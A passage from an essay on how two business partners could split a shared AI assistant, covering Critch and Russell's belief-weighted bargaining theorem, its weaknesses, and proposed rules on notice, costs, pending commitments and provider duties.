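Nora and Sam each expect 27 points from the bet, which is 90 percent of 30, so both prefer it. If they separate first and take half a cake each, each gives up 7 points by their own estimate.

Critch and Russell prove a general rule for such cases. The assistant judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they originally assigned to what the assistant has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake turns out to be red, Nora's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Sam's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Nora the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

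The shift can be large over time. Suppose the partners forecast the company's bookings, and each month Nora assigns a 60 percent chance to the actual result while Sam assigns it 40 percent. After five months, the weight given to Nora's wishes has risen from 50 to 88 percent, and the weight given to Sam's has fallen to 12 percent.

He may well reject that arrangement once he has lost. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if people still honour it after its bets are settled. If either partner were free to leave with half, whoever was wrong about the cake would claim half of it. Both partners would then end up with 20 points, and neither would have any reason to agree to the bet.

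The last column of the table suggests a stronger objection. Whatever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 points and the other gets nothing, so their combined total is always 10 points lower than if they had cut the cake. Both expect to gain only because each is confident that the other is wrong. If the two colours were in fact equally likely, each would get 15 points on average instead of 20. The theorem correctly describes what the partners would choose given their beliefs, but they would have good reason to regret that choice.

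Separation need not prevent such a bet either, since two people with their own assistants can still sign a contract, though they would lose an assistant that carries out the bet automatically. The theorem also doesn't account for people continuing to give the system new instructions, as Nora and Sam would every day. So the theorem is a fairly weak reason for them to stay together.

Critch and Russell also worry that two nations unable to agree on how a shared AI system should behave would each build their own, then neglect safety as they race to make it more powerful. This split would settle who controls each system, but the race could harm everyone else.

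### Should one partner be able to split alone?

Suppose Sam now wants to leave the business and Nora does not want to divide the assistant. No statute covers this, and the terms below are a proposal adapted from the rules for land.

Sam should be able to leave without Nora's consent and without giving a reason. The case for this is stronger than for land, because Nora can keep a working assistant after he goes, whereas a court-ordered sale takes a house from both owners. But he should be able to take only his own records and copies of suitable joint ones. If he could also have the whole account deleted, he could demand money not to do so, much as speculators have used the threat of a forced sale. Leaving should not release him from a promise to stay for a fixed period, or from a lost bet of the kind that Critch and Russell describe.

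He should also have to tell Nora. Otherwise he could quietly copy the client records and go on acting as her partner until it suited him to leave. A secret severance can give a joint tenant a similar advantage. Software could handle notice better than English law, which works poorly when nobody can prove that a notice arrived. The assistant could show Nora the notice when she next logged in and record that it had done so. It should also send a copy outside the account, in case she rarely logs in. Two weeks between notice and separation would probably be enough to sort the records, and a longer period would mostly give her time to obstruct him. The exception should be abuse, where a person in danger should be able to separate before the other finds out, as with shared phone plans.

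Each partner should pay for their own new account. They should share the cost of sorting the joint records, because both have confidences to protect. It is harder to decide who should pay for changes to custom training. Suppose retraining the model that writes quotes would cost $1,000, and Sam does not want a copy. If he doesn't mind Nora using the old one, nobody has to pay. If he insists that she retrain it without his emails, he should pay half, since he agreed to the original training and she would otherwise pay the full cost of his change of mind. He should not have to pay if the company used private emails without his permission.

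Until the split is complete, the assistant should keep the promises both partners have already approved. The splitting procedure set out earlier begins by pausing everything, which is reasonable when both agree. But if one partner could trigger that pause alone, Sam could stop the fish order for Saturday's wedding by giving notice. The assistant should place that order, but not commit shared money to anything new unless both partners approve. It should not delete anything or change either partner's access. It should refuse to advise either of them about the split, because both have told it things in confidence.

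MPAC already has a message that would help when an agent leaves. The agent can withdraw its unfinished work, let it expire, or make it available for another agent to take over with approval. Sam's assistant could hand over a June wedding this way, although the client may also have to agree.

These terms would bind Nora and Sam only if they had agreed to them or a law imposed them. A court might divide the company's own records and computers, but it could not give Sam half of the service, because the partners have only a licence to use the model. The provider could also raise its price, withdraw a feature or retire the model during the two weeks of notice, whereas no one has that power over co-owners of land.

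An agreement between the partners does not bind the provider either. If Nora holds the account and refuses to export Sam's records, he can complain that she has broken their agreement, but the provider may still take instructions only from her. Congress addressed this problem for phone lines by placing a duty on the phone company. A reliable right to leave a shared assistant would probably require a similar duty on AI providers, at least to give each user a copy of what they contributed. Partners who run an openly available model on their own computers depend less on a provider, though the model's licence may limit what they can do with their copies.
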